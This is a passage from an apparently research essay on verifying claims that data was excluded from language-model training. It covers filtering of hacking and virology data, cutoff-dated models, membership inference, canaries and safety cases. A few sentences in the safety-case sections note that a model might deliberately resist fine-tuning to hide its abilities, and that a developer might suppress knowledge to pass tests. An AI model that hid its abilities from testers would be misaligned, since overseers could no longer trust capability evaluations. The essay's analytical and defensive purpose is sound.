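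A proof that certain data was excluded from Moonshot's mid-training could be correct and still not cover the stage in which the model was trained on most of its text.

### Why facts go and skills stay

Filtering removed specialist facts almost completely from the small models, but it removed only a modest part of a practical skill from K3.1 Pro. A hypothesis from O'Brien and colleagues fits both results. They suggest that a model can learn precise facts of science and engineering only from the small share of documents that contain them, so removing those documents removes the facts. Behaviour that requires no precise knowledge can arise from almost any text. They proposed this to explain why filtering doesn't work well against toxic language, since models that other researchers had trained on data cleaned of toxic text were not consistently harder to turn toxic again.

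Writing exploits lies somewhere between the two. It uses some specialist facts, such as the details of known flaws, but most of the work is ordinary programming: reading unfamiliar code, understanding how a program uses memory, running something, seeing it fail and trying again. Moonshot deliberately kept the training data for these skills. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent. According to Maier, Moonshot ran the additional reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. This training would probably make a model better at writing exploits even if none of the tasks involved one.

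Alternatively, K3.1 Pro's extra training may have taught it little about hacking and mainly made it better at using what the base model had already learned in pretraining. If so, filtering the pretraining data as well might produce a much larger fall. Moonshot's figures can't distinguish the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

The comparison with the small models is also poorly controlled. The teams that found near-total ignorance filtered from the start of training, used models hundreds of times smaller than K3, and mostly tested recall. Moonshot filtered only the later stages and tested what its model could do. To learn whether the subject explains the different results, someone would have to train a large model from scratch without hacking data and an otherwise identical model with it, then test both on the facts and the practice of hacking. None of these teams did this, and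 at K3's size it would cost far more than $476,000.

Rathi and Radford point out another reason to expect skills to survive filtering. Their classifier looks for text *about* medicine, but a developer who wants to remove an ability would need to find the text that *improves* it, and some of that text never mentions the subject. For example, a tutorial on fixing memory errors in one's own programs teaches much of what an attacker needs to know, but a filter for hacking would probably keep it because it doesn't discuss attacking other people's programs.

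## Checking an exclusion claim against the model's behaviour

The researchers who built filtered models knew what they had removed and could test what was left. An outside verifier often has only a finished model to question and the developer's claim about which documents were excluded. Claims about dates are the easiest to check by questioning the model. If a developer says that nothing in the corpus is later than a certain year, the verifier doesn't have to decide what a subject includes, and a fact's date usually shows whether it is too recent for the model to know.

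### Models that should know nothing after a certain year

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe training a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works that old are in the public domain in the United States.

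Dating text is hard because a catalogue can give a modern document the wrong year, and an old book can carry a recent introduction or footnotes. The team therefore filtered the corpus with a classifier that looked for sequences of words that didn't belong in the period. Some later text still got through. When asked who was president in 1936, an earlier 7-billion-weight version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, said that he took office in 1933 and listed three of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight model also knew some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

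A well-read person in 1930 might have guessed that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president, but could not have named laws that nobody had drafted yet. The model's answer gave the wrong year for two of the three laws, but these errors don't support the exclusion claim, because even inaccurate knowledge of the New Deal has to come from text written after 1930.

Outsiders could expose the leak by asking the model questions, but they couldn't find the pages that caused it. In *Introducing talkie*, a blog post about the launch, Willison (2026) noted that the team had released the weights and hoped it would later release the training data too.

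Modern knowledge could also have reached talkie in other ways. Levine and colleagues found that the newest software for transcribing scanned pages, which is built on language models, tends to insert modern facts into old text. In the later stages of training, one Claude model graded talkie's answers, and the team fine-tuned talkie on conversations held by another. So even if the team dated its books correctly, models trained on the modern web helped train talkie.

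Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to talkie, using the probability it gave to the text. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A model with a true cutoff would show this pattern, but so did a model that knew about the United Nations, because a few stray documents hardly change an average over thousands of events.

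They also tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program. Each model saw some Python functions as examples and had 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than matching models trained on the web, and their only correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In their best result, the prompt contained a function that shifted letters forward by five places, and the model wrote the reverse function by changing a plus to a minus. This isn't evidence of leaked code, because the prompt supplied the Python.

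### How much a clean score is worth

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, gave several models of this kind the same quiz on events from Wikipedia's timelines, asking what each event was and when it happened. Strict grading required the right year and a correct detail that the question hadn't supplied, while lenient grading required only the detail.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict (lenient) | Later events, strict (lenient) |
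|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
| TypewriterLM, best version | 1913 | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% (13.5%) | 0.0% (0.2%) |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% (0.5%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

TimeCapsuleLLM answered no questions about later events correctly, but it couldn't answer questions about earlier ones either, so its record is almost no evidence that its corpus is clean. Talkie's score is stronger evidence. By the strict standard, it correctly answered none of the 1,025 questions about events after its cutoff. It should have answered about 350 if its corpus had covered those events as thoroughly as earlier ones. The corpus therefore contains far less about the world after 1930 than about the world before it. The quiz did not rule out some later material, which Levine and colleagues had already found in the corpus.

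Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, so they could search its corpus for the source of a leak. The model had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an early version had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both facts to long-running serials, a yearbook of mineral resources that began in 1882 and the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The catalogue dated every volume by the year its series began, so later volumes got into the corpus. They could not trace a third fact, the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

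Testing for the same signs that the developer used to clean the data can also mislead a verifier. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, acknowledges that such a test shows that the team applied its cleaning rules, not that the corpus is clean.

### COVID-19 in predictions from 2019

Economists have the opposite worry, that a model asked to forecast from old documents will use information about later events from its training data. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 extracts from 1,000 corporate earnings calls from September to November 2019. They asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020 using only information available at the time. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8 percent of the answers, although it had not been coined when the calls took place. When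 they left out the instruction to ignore later information, the term appeared in 12.2 percent.

Llama 2's pretraining data ran to September 2022, so its developer, Meta, had made no false claim. If Meta had claimed a cutoff in 2019, a single answer naming COVID-19 would have refuted it. Other signs were weaker. Answers about 2020 mentioned pandemics, disease outbreaks or supply chains more often than answers about 2019 (26.6 percent against 19.7 percent), but a good forecaster might have worried about supply chains anyway. The model also picked the winner in 70 to 80 percent of very close elections for the US House of Representatives. Any one correct pick could have been a lucky guess, but that success rate is hard to explain without knowledge of the results.

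Sarkar and Vafa call their tests one-sided because they can detect later knowledge but can't show that there is none. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) suggests how much a test can miss. It measures the probability that a newer Llama model gives to "up" or "down" instead of "unknown" when asked about a company at a given date. For earnings calls, the yearly average of this probability peaked at about 5 percent in 2020, well inside the period the training data covered.

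Later knowledge can also enter a corpus in which every document is correctly dated. Sarkar and Vafa describe a collection of old financial news that covers only companies still in business years later. A model trained on it would be too optimistic about small companies, because the ones that failed are missing. A developer could prove that the collection contains nothing written after the cutoff, even though someone used later information to choose what went in.

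### Inferring membership from familiarity

A verifier can't use dates to detect most excluded documents. A paper on growing a virus, for example, resembles hundreds of others and contains similar facts. The verifier can try membership inference instead. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text, but some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. Stronger methods correct for this by training many reference models, some with the text and some without, as in the counterfactual memorization experiments, and checking which group the model being tested resembles.

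*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes training more than 4,000 reference models to test how well membership inference can work. The best score under normal training conditions was just under 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. The score rose to about 0.8 for a model that went through its data ten times, which developers rarely do with a whole corpus.

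They then looked at the 1,000 texts that the method ranked as most likely to have been in one model's training data, and 713 of them had been. Half of the candidate texts were training data, so a high ranking raised the odds that a text was training data by a factor of about 2.5. If an auditor initially thought there was a 1 percent chance that a developer had trained on a certain paper, a high ranking would raise that to about 2.5 percent.

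*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on larger models, up to 32 billion weights, whose developers had published all the training data. The best methods averaged 0.68. The study matched the training and comparison texts as closely as possible for quality, date and wording. Without this matching, some scores changed by as much as 0.42, so a method can look excellent merely because the two groups of texts differ in style.

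Fine-tuning data is easier to detect. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.98 for GPT-2 after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1 percent of other texts, the method identified 66.3 percent of the fine-tuning texts. Membership inference is therefore better suited to checking claims about a small final stage of training than claims about the whole corpus.

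### Why familiarity cannot prove presence

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a much better method would not settle whether a model was trained on a given person's data. To convince a judge, an accuser has to show how rarely the method gives a positive result when the developer has not used the text. Measuring this means training the same model repeatedly without the text. Hayes and colleagues could do so because they built all the models. An outsider doesn't know the rest of a commercial model's training data and couldn't afford to retrain the model anyway.

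Researchers have tried to estimate the false alarm rate in other ways. Some run the method on articles published after the model's cutoff, which cannot have been in the training data. But those articles cover new events, so they differ from the suspect text in ways unrelated to training. Others compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues reject this too, using the example of Harry Potter. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A developer removes every excerpt of the books from its corpus and trains a model on the rest. The Harry Potter version will still score as more familiar than a draft with the other name, because publication spread the name Harry Potter to encyclopedia pages, reviews and fan sites that remain in the corpus.

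A model that can summarize a book may never have trained on it. An honest developer is most likely to be falsely accused when its corpus contains texts similar to the excluded one. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership inference methods often misclassify near neighbours of a training text as training texts. Their experiments suggest that these methods can show that a model has learned some group of similar texts, but not which of those texts it was trained on.

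### Planting a random string

The false alarm rate is easy to calculate if chance decides what the suspect text contains. A canary is a random string that someone plants in a document for this purpose. Suppose the publisher of the Port Ellery almanac does this before putting a new edition online:

1. The publisher generates 1,000 random strings of the same length.
2. It draws one of them by lot, hides it in the code of the web page where only automated collectors will read it, and keeps the other 999 private.
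3. After a developer releases a model and claims to have excluded the almanac, the publisher measures the probability that the model gives to each of the 1,000 strings.
4. It ranks them from most to least probable.

If no copy of the page influenced the model, the model is independent of the draw, so the planted string is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. In general, Zhang, Das and colleagues prove that if a model never trained on a planted string, the string lands in the top *k* of *N* candidates with a probability of at most *k*/*N*. The proof requires no knowledge of the training data or method, but the string must be drawn at random and must not influence what other people write, so it should be meaningless and out of sight.

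A publisher that tests 1,000 pages, with a separate draw for each, should expect about one planted string to come first by luck even if the developer is honest. But if it tests 100 pages and ten of the planted strings come first, the probability of that happening by luck is less than one in a quadrillion.

The publisher has to plant canaries before the developer collects the data, so they are no use for texts already in circulation. The publisher also needs access to the model's probabilities. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) warns that anyone who can tell canaries from ordinary data can filter them out before training and make the audit useless. A developer could, for example, strip the string from the almanac and train on everything else.

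Watermarking spreads the random signal over the whole text, which makes it harder to strip. The writer uses software that slightly favours a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary, and a model trained on enough of the text picks up the same preference. Zhang, Das and colleagues cite work that reliably detected this preference when as little as 5 percent of the training text carried the watermark. The method may work for checking fine-tuning data, but no single publisher supplies 5 percent of a web corpus.

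### Fifty tokens against one fact

Long verbatim output can be strong evidence without any planting. Suppose a model continues a short prompt with 50 tokens that exactly match a passage in an excluded book. Assume that a model that had never seen the passage would give each correct token a probability of 0.2 on average (strictly, the geometric average). The chance of producing all 50 is then

0.2⁵⁰ ≈ 1 × 10⁻³⁵.

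A verifier who tried a million prompts would raise the chance only to about 10⁻²⁹. This result depends heavily on the assumed probability of 0.2 per token. For a single prompt, the chance is about 10⁻¹⁵ at 0.5 per token and about half a percent at 0.9, which is plausible for a software licence or a list of numbers. So the test needs a passage that could have continued in many other ways, and a prompt that doesn't contain the text.

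A correct fact is much weaker evidence because there are fewer possible answers. A model that has learned roughly how large Port Ellery was might pick from 50 round figures and output 84,000 by luck one time in 50. A model trained on the two tables can calculate the figure. A name such as "COVID-19" is evidence of intermediate strength, because it is short but nobody could have deduced it.

A 50-token match still doesn't show which document the model learned the text from. The model may have trained on a quotation or on many near-copies, as in the experiments where Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deleted the exact passages. Verbatim output refutes the claim that no copy was in the data, but one particular file may still have been absent.

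### What a negative result limits

A positive result from one of these stronger tests can refute an exclusion claim or expose a copy that the developer didn't declare. A negative result only puts an upper bound on how much the model absorbed. Hayes and colleagues found that the texts their method correctly identified as training data were no easier to extract from the model than others. Even the easiest of them would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90 percent confidence. A model's failure to reproduce a text is therefore almost no evidence that the developer excluded it.

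A negative result is more informative when the verifier knows what the same test finds for comparable text that the developer did use. For talkie, the questions about events before 1931 provided this comparison. For a canary, the developer could agree to train on some planted strings at known frequencies. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) explains that an auditor who controls the planted records knows how often each one appeared and can see which ones the finished model reveals. If the model reveals strings that appeared ten times but not those that appeared once, its failure to reveal a supposedly excluded string suggests that the string appeared fewer than ten times.

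A dishonest developer can also train a model on the excluded documents and then suppress the knowledge, so that the model appears not to have it. After Lee and colleagues suppressed a model's Korean ability, fine-tuning restored it, so a verifier with access to the weights should also test how fast the model relearns the subject.

### Telling a false proof from a leak and from inference

Suppose the Port Ellery model passes its cryptographic checks, then answers 84,000 when a verifier asks for the population in a closed-book test. The developer may have secretly trained on the almanac, in which case the proof describes the wrong dataset. Or the proof may be true, but a newspaper in the corpus repeats the almanac's figure. The model may also have multiplied the numbers in the two tables.

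The verifier should first confirm that it is testing the committed weights, with no search tool, stored memory or hidden instructions that could supply the answer. It can then ask questions for which copying and calculating would give different answers. Mistakes in the almanac are especially useful for this. If the almanac misprints another city's population as 17,000 and the tables multiply to 71,000, a model that answers 17,000 got it from the almanac or from something based on it. The verifier can also ask about cities that appear in the tables but not in the almanac. A model that does as well on those as on Port Ellery is probably calculating, while one that is right only about cities in the almanac probably isn't.

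| Observation | Secret training on the almanac | Paraphrase or copy in the corpus | Inference from the tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planted string ranks first | Expected if the developer left it in | Only if the copy kept the string | 1 in 1,000 |
| The model recites a long, unpredictable passage | Possible | Possible from quotations or near-copies | Practically impossible |
| The model repeats the misprint | Likely | Likely if the text copied it | Very unlikely |
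| The model knows cities that only the tables cover | Not explained | Not explained | Expected |
| A search of the committed dataset finds the source | No | Yes | Finds only the tables |

From the model's answers, a verifier can tell fairly well whether the model inferred the almanac's contents or copied them. But the answers can't establish whether the developer lied about excluding the almanac or a copy leaked into the training data, because a model trained on the almanac and one trained on a good copy may behave identically. To distinguish a lie from a leak, the verifier, or an auditor whom the developer trusts, has to search the committed dataset.

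The search is simplest for a canary. Nobody can paraphrase a random string, so it either appears in the dataset or it doesn't. If it does, a copy got past the filter, and the proof about the original file may still be valid. If it doesn't, and its rank is too high to be chance, the knowledge came from outside the declared data, perhaps through the starting weights or a teacher model. Facts are harder to find because they can appear in any wording. Luo and colleagues had their whole corpus and no reason to deceive anyone, and they still couldn't find where their model had learned about the International Labour Organization. A verifier who fails to find a source therefore shouldn't conclude that the developer lied.

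If the developer saved the weights at intervals, as Choi and colleagues' protocol requires, the verifier can test each saved copy to find the first one that gives the planted string an unusually high probability. The verifier can then rerun the training between that copy and the previous one, using the declared data. If the retrained model doesn't learn the string, the declared data for that interval are incomplete.

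To test an exclusion claim about a fact, the verifier could train a small model on the committed dataset and ask it the same question. If it answers correctly, the declared data are enough to explain the original answer, so that answer is not evidence of a false proof. If it fails, the result is ambiguous, because a larger model might have been able to combine the tables. Only a model of the original size would resolve the ambiguity, and few verifiers could afford to train one.

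## The weight of exclusion evidence in a safety case

People usually check an exclusion claim to help them make a decision, such as whether a developer may publish a model's weights. The proof is then one piece of evidence among several, and someone has to explain how it bears on the danger. Engineers in other industries give this explanation in a document called a safety case, which the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

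### Safety cases and the inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. The reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. In the paper's example, the developer has to show that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year.

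Buhl and colleagues require a safety case's argument to reach a conclusion about outcomes, so showing that the developer followed good methods isn't enough. An exclusion proof is evidence about methods, because it establishes how the developer made the model. A safety case that relies on one must also argue that a model made this way can't cause the harm in question.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), that restrictions around it would stop it (control), that it reliably behaves well although it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers judge it safe (deference). An inability argument has to hold even if someone removes every restriction. It goes as follows:

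1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, lists the ways in which users or the model itself could cause the harm.
2. The team designs harmless proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out anything on the list.
3. The team fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of these tasks, and the model still fails.
4. The developer argues that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
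5. The developer argues that the model won't gain the ability later, through further learning or modification.
6. The developer argues that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm.

Clymer and colleagues think inability arguments can be very convincing for weak models but will not last, since a model that could do half of the world's paid mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) also expects them to fail for sufficiently advanced systems. In biology, leading developers were becoming unable to make such arguments by 2025. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it tightened safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons.

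Filtering can preserve the argument for one subject at a time. A generally capable model may still not know a particular laboratory technique, if it can't use its general ability to work the technique out.

### Where an exclusion proof attaches

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard notation to set out an inability argument for hacking. A broad claim rests on narrower claims, and the narrowest rest on evidence. The developer also records "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false even if the evidence is sound.

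The same notation works for a claim about a hazardous subject. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights and claims that the model can't materially help an untrained person carry out a dangerous virology technique. The table breaks this claim into six narrower ones.

| Narrower claim | Main evidence | Use of the exclusion proof | Objection that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red team has found the main ways the model could help | Expert review | None | An attacker thinks of another way |
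| The excluded papers did not shape the weights | Exclusion proof, training records, lineage | Direct support | Small undeclared additions, unrecorded stages |
| The retained data neither teach nor imply the technique | Classifier results, tests of inference | None | Paraphrases, or a model that works it out |
| The model fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning | Capability tests | Helps to explain the failure | The tests miss an ability |
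| The model still fails with relevant text or tools | Open-book tests | None | Users supply better text than the testers did |
| Nobody can easily train the ability into the model | Relearning tests | Helps to explain slow relearning | An attacker trains for longer |

The proof directly supports only one of the six claims. To infer from the absence of the papers that the knowledge is absent, the developer needs a step that Goemans and colleagues call substitution, in which a claim about one thing stands in for a claim about another. They use it to infer that a model is bad at finding software flaws because it fails a set of test problems. That inference is valid only if the problems resemble real ones, which the developer has to state and defend as a separate claim. Similarly, a safety case that cites an exclusion proof has a gap unless it also states and defends the claim that the retained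 data neither teach nor imply the technique.

Goemans and colleagues also separate familiar kinds of cyberattack, which testers can list, from new kinds that nobody has seen. For the new kinds, they rely on monitoring after release and a promise to revise the safety case. Excluding documents from training has the same limit, because a developer can leave out only documents that exist. Monitoring helps less once the weights are public, and Goemans and colleagues note that a safety case for such a model needs more foresight because the developer can't withdraw it.

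The claim about relearning needs to specify how much further training the model must withstand. The example in Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for later training that uses more than a tenth of the pretraining computation. The longest relearning test in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/1,800 of the original number of training tokens, which covers less than a hundredth of such a buffer.

For a hosted model, the developer could make a control argument instead. Clymer and colleagues classify keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model as a control method, which the developer combines with continuous checks that the model has not reacquired the knowledge. But control arguments require secure weights, so a developer that publishes the weights is left with only the more demanding inability argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of an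 inability claim, that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and pairs it with evidence that the system refuses forbidden requests. Refusal is poor support for that claim because fine-tuning can remove it. Evidence that the model never learned the subject supports the claim much better, although someone could still teach the model the subject later.

### What the proof adds

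With an exclusion proof, a reviewer no longer has to trust the developer's claim about which documents it left out of the training data. Even an honest developer can be wrong about this, for example if an engineer ran the filter on an old copy of the corpus.

The proof can also show that excluded documents were not added in later training. Clymer and colleagues describe a model that can't develop biological weapons when testers examine it, but later trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers the missing steps. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* says a safety case should follow a system from the start of development until its retirement. A developer that updates its model every few weeks could commit to each new batch of data and prove again that the excluded papers are absent. This would catch a data supplier who slipped the original papers into a fine-tuning set, but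 not the professors' conversations, which are new text.

The third benefit concerns models with hidden abilities. Fine-tuning is supposed to bring these out, but Clymer and colleagues list several ways it can fail. The demonstrations may use a different method from the model's own, the training may go wrong, there may be too few examples, or a sufficiently advanced model may deliberately resist the training. In each case, the model would appear to a tester to lack the ability. The same can happen when a developer has suppressed a subject instead of excluding it from the training data.

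An exclusion proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves under test, so it can't be distorted by the model holding back or the developer suppressing the subject. If the model was never trained on the papers, it can't be hiding anything it learned from them, but it could still be hiding something it learned or inferred from the retained text.

The proof also helps when the model succeeds after fine-tuning. The demonstrations may have brought out old knowledge or taught the model something new, and it's impossible to tell which from the test score alone. A valid proof makes new learning the more likely explanation. This is reassuring for a hosted model that users can't fine-tune, but it makes little difference for a model with published weights, because an attacker can run the same fine-tuning.

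### An illustrative update

A regulator can use Bayes' rule, which gives how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate, to combine these kinds of evidence. The numbers in this example are invented, and the example is useful only for seeing how the evidence fits together. Goemans and colleagues would object to using such numbers in a real decision, since they think tying test results to a numerical risk threshold suggests a rigour that nobody has yet achieved.

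Imagine 1,000 models that developers might submit. The regulator believes that 20 percent of them could materially help with the technique, which makes 200 capable models and 800 incapable ones. It makes two further assumptions:

- *The proof.* Developers can present a valid exclusion proof for 90 percent of the incapable models. The rest have no proof because, for example, the developer kept poor records. Developers can also present one for 50 percent of the capable models, which picked up the subject from something other than the excluded papers.
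- *The tests.* Of the incapable models, 95 percent fail the capability tests, and the rest pass by luck or by exploiting patterns in the questions. Of the capable models, 30 percent also fail, because the tests miss what they can do.

| Evidence | Capable models that fit it | Incapable models that fit it | Chance that the model is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Valid proof | 100 | 720 | 12% |
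| Failed tests | 60 | 760 | 7% |
| Both, if independent | 30 | 684 | 4% |

With these numbers, the tests are stronger evidence than the proof, which lowers the remaining doubt from 7 to 4 percent. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1 percent as a possible limit on the chance of catastrophe. If only a capable model could cause one, then to stay within that limit with the tests alone, the developer would also have to show that a capable model would do so no more than about 1.4 percent of the time. With the proof as well, the figure could be as high as 2.4 percent.

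The 4 percent depends on independence, meaning that the tests miss capable models with a proof as often as capable models without one. This may be false in either direction. Suppose most of the capable models that the tests miss learned the subject from the excluded papers, and their developers then suppressed that knowledge. Those models can't have an honest proof. If only 10 of the 60 missed models have one, the chance that a model with both kinds of evidence is capable falls to 1.4 percent. The proof is most valuable in this case because requiring it rules out most of the missed models.

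Suppose instead that capable models fail the tests because they have to reconstruct the technique from general knowledge, which takes longer than the tests allow. All 60 might then have valid proofs, in which case the chance that a model with both kinds of evidence is capable would be 8 percent. That is slightly higher than with the tests alone, so the regulator would have learned nothing useful from the proof.

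### When models can infer what was excluded

The least well supported number in the example is the share of capable models that come with a valid proof, which is set at 50 percent. This share depends mainly on how easily a model can learn the subject without the excluded papers. It might be 5 percent for a subject made up of arbitrary measurements with no trace elsewhere in the corpus. If a strong model can work out the subject from textbooks, the share might be as high as it is for incapable models. The next table leaves the other numbers unchanged and treats the two kinds of evidence as independent.

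| Capable models with a valid proof | Chance of capability after the proof | Chance after the proof and failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| 80% | 18.2% | 6.6% |
| 90% | 20.0% | 7.3% |

In the top row, the proof is stronger evidence than the tests. In the bottom row, the proof provides no evidence, because a capable model is as likely to have one as an incapable model, and the 7.3 percent comes entirely from the tests. The cryptographic proof is valid in every row, and the regulator's estimate changes only with its beliefs about the retained data and the model's reasoning.

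Better reasoning would also raise the starting estimate. If the regulator thought that 40 percent of new models were capable, and the proof were worthless, failed tests would lower the estimate only to 17 percent. A safety case adequate for one model could therefore fail for its successor, even if both were trained on the same filtered corpus and had equally good proofs.

### What developers disclose

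Outsiders can check some published accounts of filtering much more fully than others. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code, training data and models, so anyone can search the data for a given paper. The only claim outsiders must still take on trust is that the released models were trained on the released data.

When OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it said that it had filtered some text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from the pretraining data. In a worst-case test, its own researchers also fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the result stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. The filtering supports the claim that the model starts without the filtered knowledge, and the fine-tuning tests how capable a skilled attacker could make it. Outsiders could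 repeat the fine-tuning on the published weights, but they had no way to check the filtering, which an exclusion proof could have covered.

Moonshot reported that its filter cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on its exploit test from 90.5 to 81.0 percent. According to Maier, the test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and gives the model three attempts at each task.

Moonshot didn't make an inability argument, and couldn't have for a model that completes 81 percent of such tasks. It argued that the model would not extend the frontier of hacking ability, because closed models that had been public for at least three months were still ahead. Constantin (2026) adds in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7 percent by Moonshot's count. The filter therefore took K3.1 Pro from above that rival to below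 it. Proof that Moonshot had removed the hacking data would support a claim about what the company did, but the case for release would still rest on the comparison with other models.

The AI company Reflection made a similar comparison for its first open-weight model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists data filtering among the model's safety measures, but the filters it describes removed duplicates, personal data and adult content. Reflection plans to filter for particular kinds of harm in the future. On a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61 percent, the highest of 13 open models. The median score for expert biologists answering questions in their own areas was below 31 percent. Reflection still rates Beam's biological risk as limited, because it judges that the model adds nothing material to what comparable open models already offer. A reader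 who saw only the phrase "pretraining data filtering" might assume that the company had removed hazardous biology, and a list of the excluded documents would correct that.

The EU's code of practice lists data filtering as an example of a safety measure, so developers that cite the code have a reason to offer evidence that they filtered their data. An exclusion proof would serve well as that evidence. Showing that the filter made the model safe would also require the rest of the claims in the table.

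### How far filtering suffices

Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, said that after filtering "the resulting model had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even when people tried to train it further. The University of Oxford quoted him in *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, an article published with the study in 2025. Another person who worked on the study has described its result in very different terms.

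Casper's statement reasonably summarizes how little the filtered models knew and how slowly they relearned. As a general claim, it is too strong, because those models could still use dangerous text in a prompt, and a model that keeps its knowledge of ordinary biology has some basis for learning more. The Oxford article describes filtering as one powerful tool among others for developers of open models, which is closer to what the paper supports.

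By late 2026 Kyle O'Brien, joint lead author with Casper, had become worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. O'Brien now considers it insufficient by itself for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them on the missing material or put it in the prompt. A robust method would have to stop a published model from learning the subject later and from reasoning about it in a prompt. O'Brien doesn't think anyone knows how to do this, and expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. O'Brien also regrets that the paper focused on what filtering can do and didn't try harder to defeat it.

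The two views mostly concern different claims in the safety case. Casper describes the weights on the day of release, and O'Brien describes what an attacker can do with them afterwards. An exclusion proof could support Casper's claim but would not answer O'Brien's objection. The two do disagree about how much a model's ignorance at release matters. That depends on the attacker, since the filter hinders someone who would have relied on the model for the knowledge far more than someone who already has the right papers and the skill to fine-tune a model.

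It is less clear that many companies make the mistake O'Brien fears. O'Brien's main example is Moonshot, whose filter made headlines despite its modest effect. But Moonshot published the modest result itself, and Maier suggests that other developers report the same comparison.

### Agreements between states

Exclusion proofs might have another use between governments that don't trust each other. A state is unlikely to let a rival's testers examine its most capable models, so each would need some other evidence that the other is keeping to an agreement. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to get it:

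- Software built into specialised AI chips occasionally saves a copy of the weights being trained.
- The developer keeps a record of each training run, including its data.
- Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that the saved weights could have come from the recorded runs.
- Governments track the sale of chips, so that nobody can train a model on hidden ones.

Shavit says inspectors could, for example, check in this way whether a language model's training text contains code for exploiting software flaws. A promise to leave such code out is an exclusion claim.

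The argument for such agreements starts from the fact that harmful and harmless training look the same from outside, since both use the same chips and differ at most in code and data. Shavit compares this with uranium, which the same centrifuges can enrich for a power station or for a bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries can use nuclear power, and inspectors check that they aren't making weapons. If governments can't tell the two kinds of training apart, they may restrict chips altogether, as the United States began to do with China in 2022. If inspectors could verify what was left out of the training data, governments would have a reason to loosen those restrictions. Each side could also spend time on safety without fearing that the other was secretly skipping it.

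Shavit's scheme only covers large training runs, however, and a state could add an excluded subject in a small one. The relearning test in *Deep Ignorance* did not bring the filtered models up to the level of the unfiltered one, but a state could train a hundred times longer and still use only a small fraction of the computation that inspectors would watch for. A state also has its own experts and copies of the excluded papers. Verified exclusion would therefore be weak evidence of what a state's own laboratories can do with a model.

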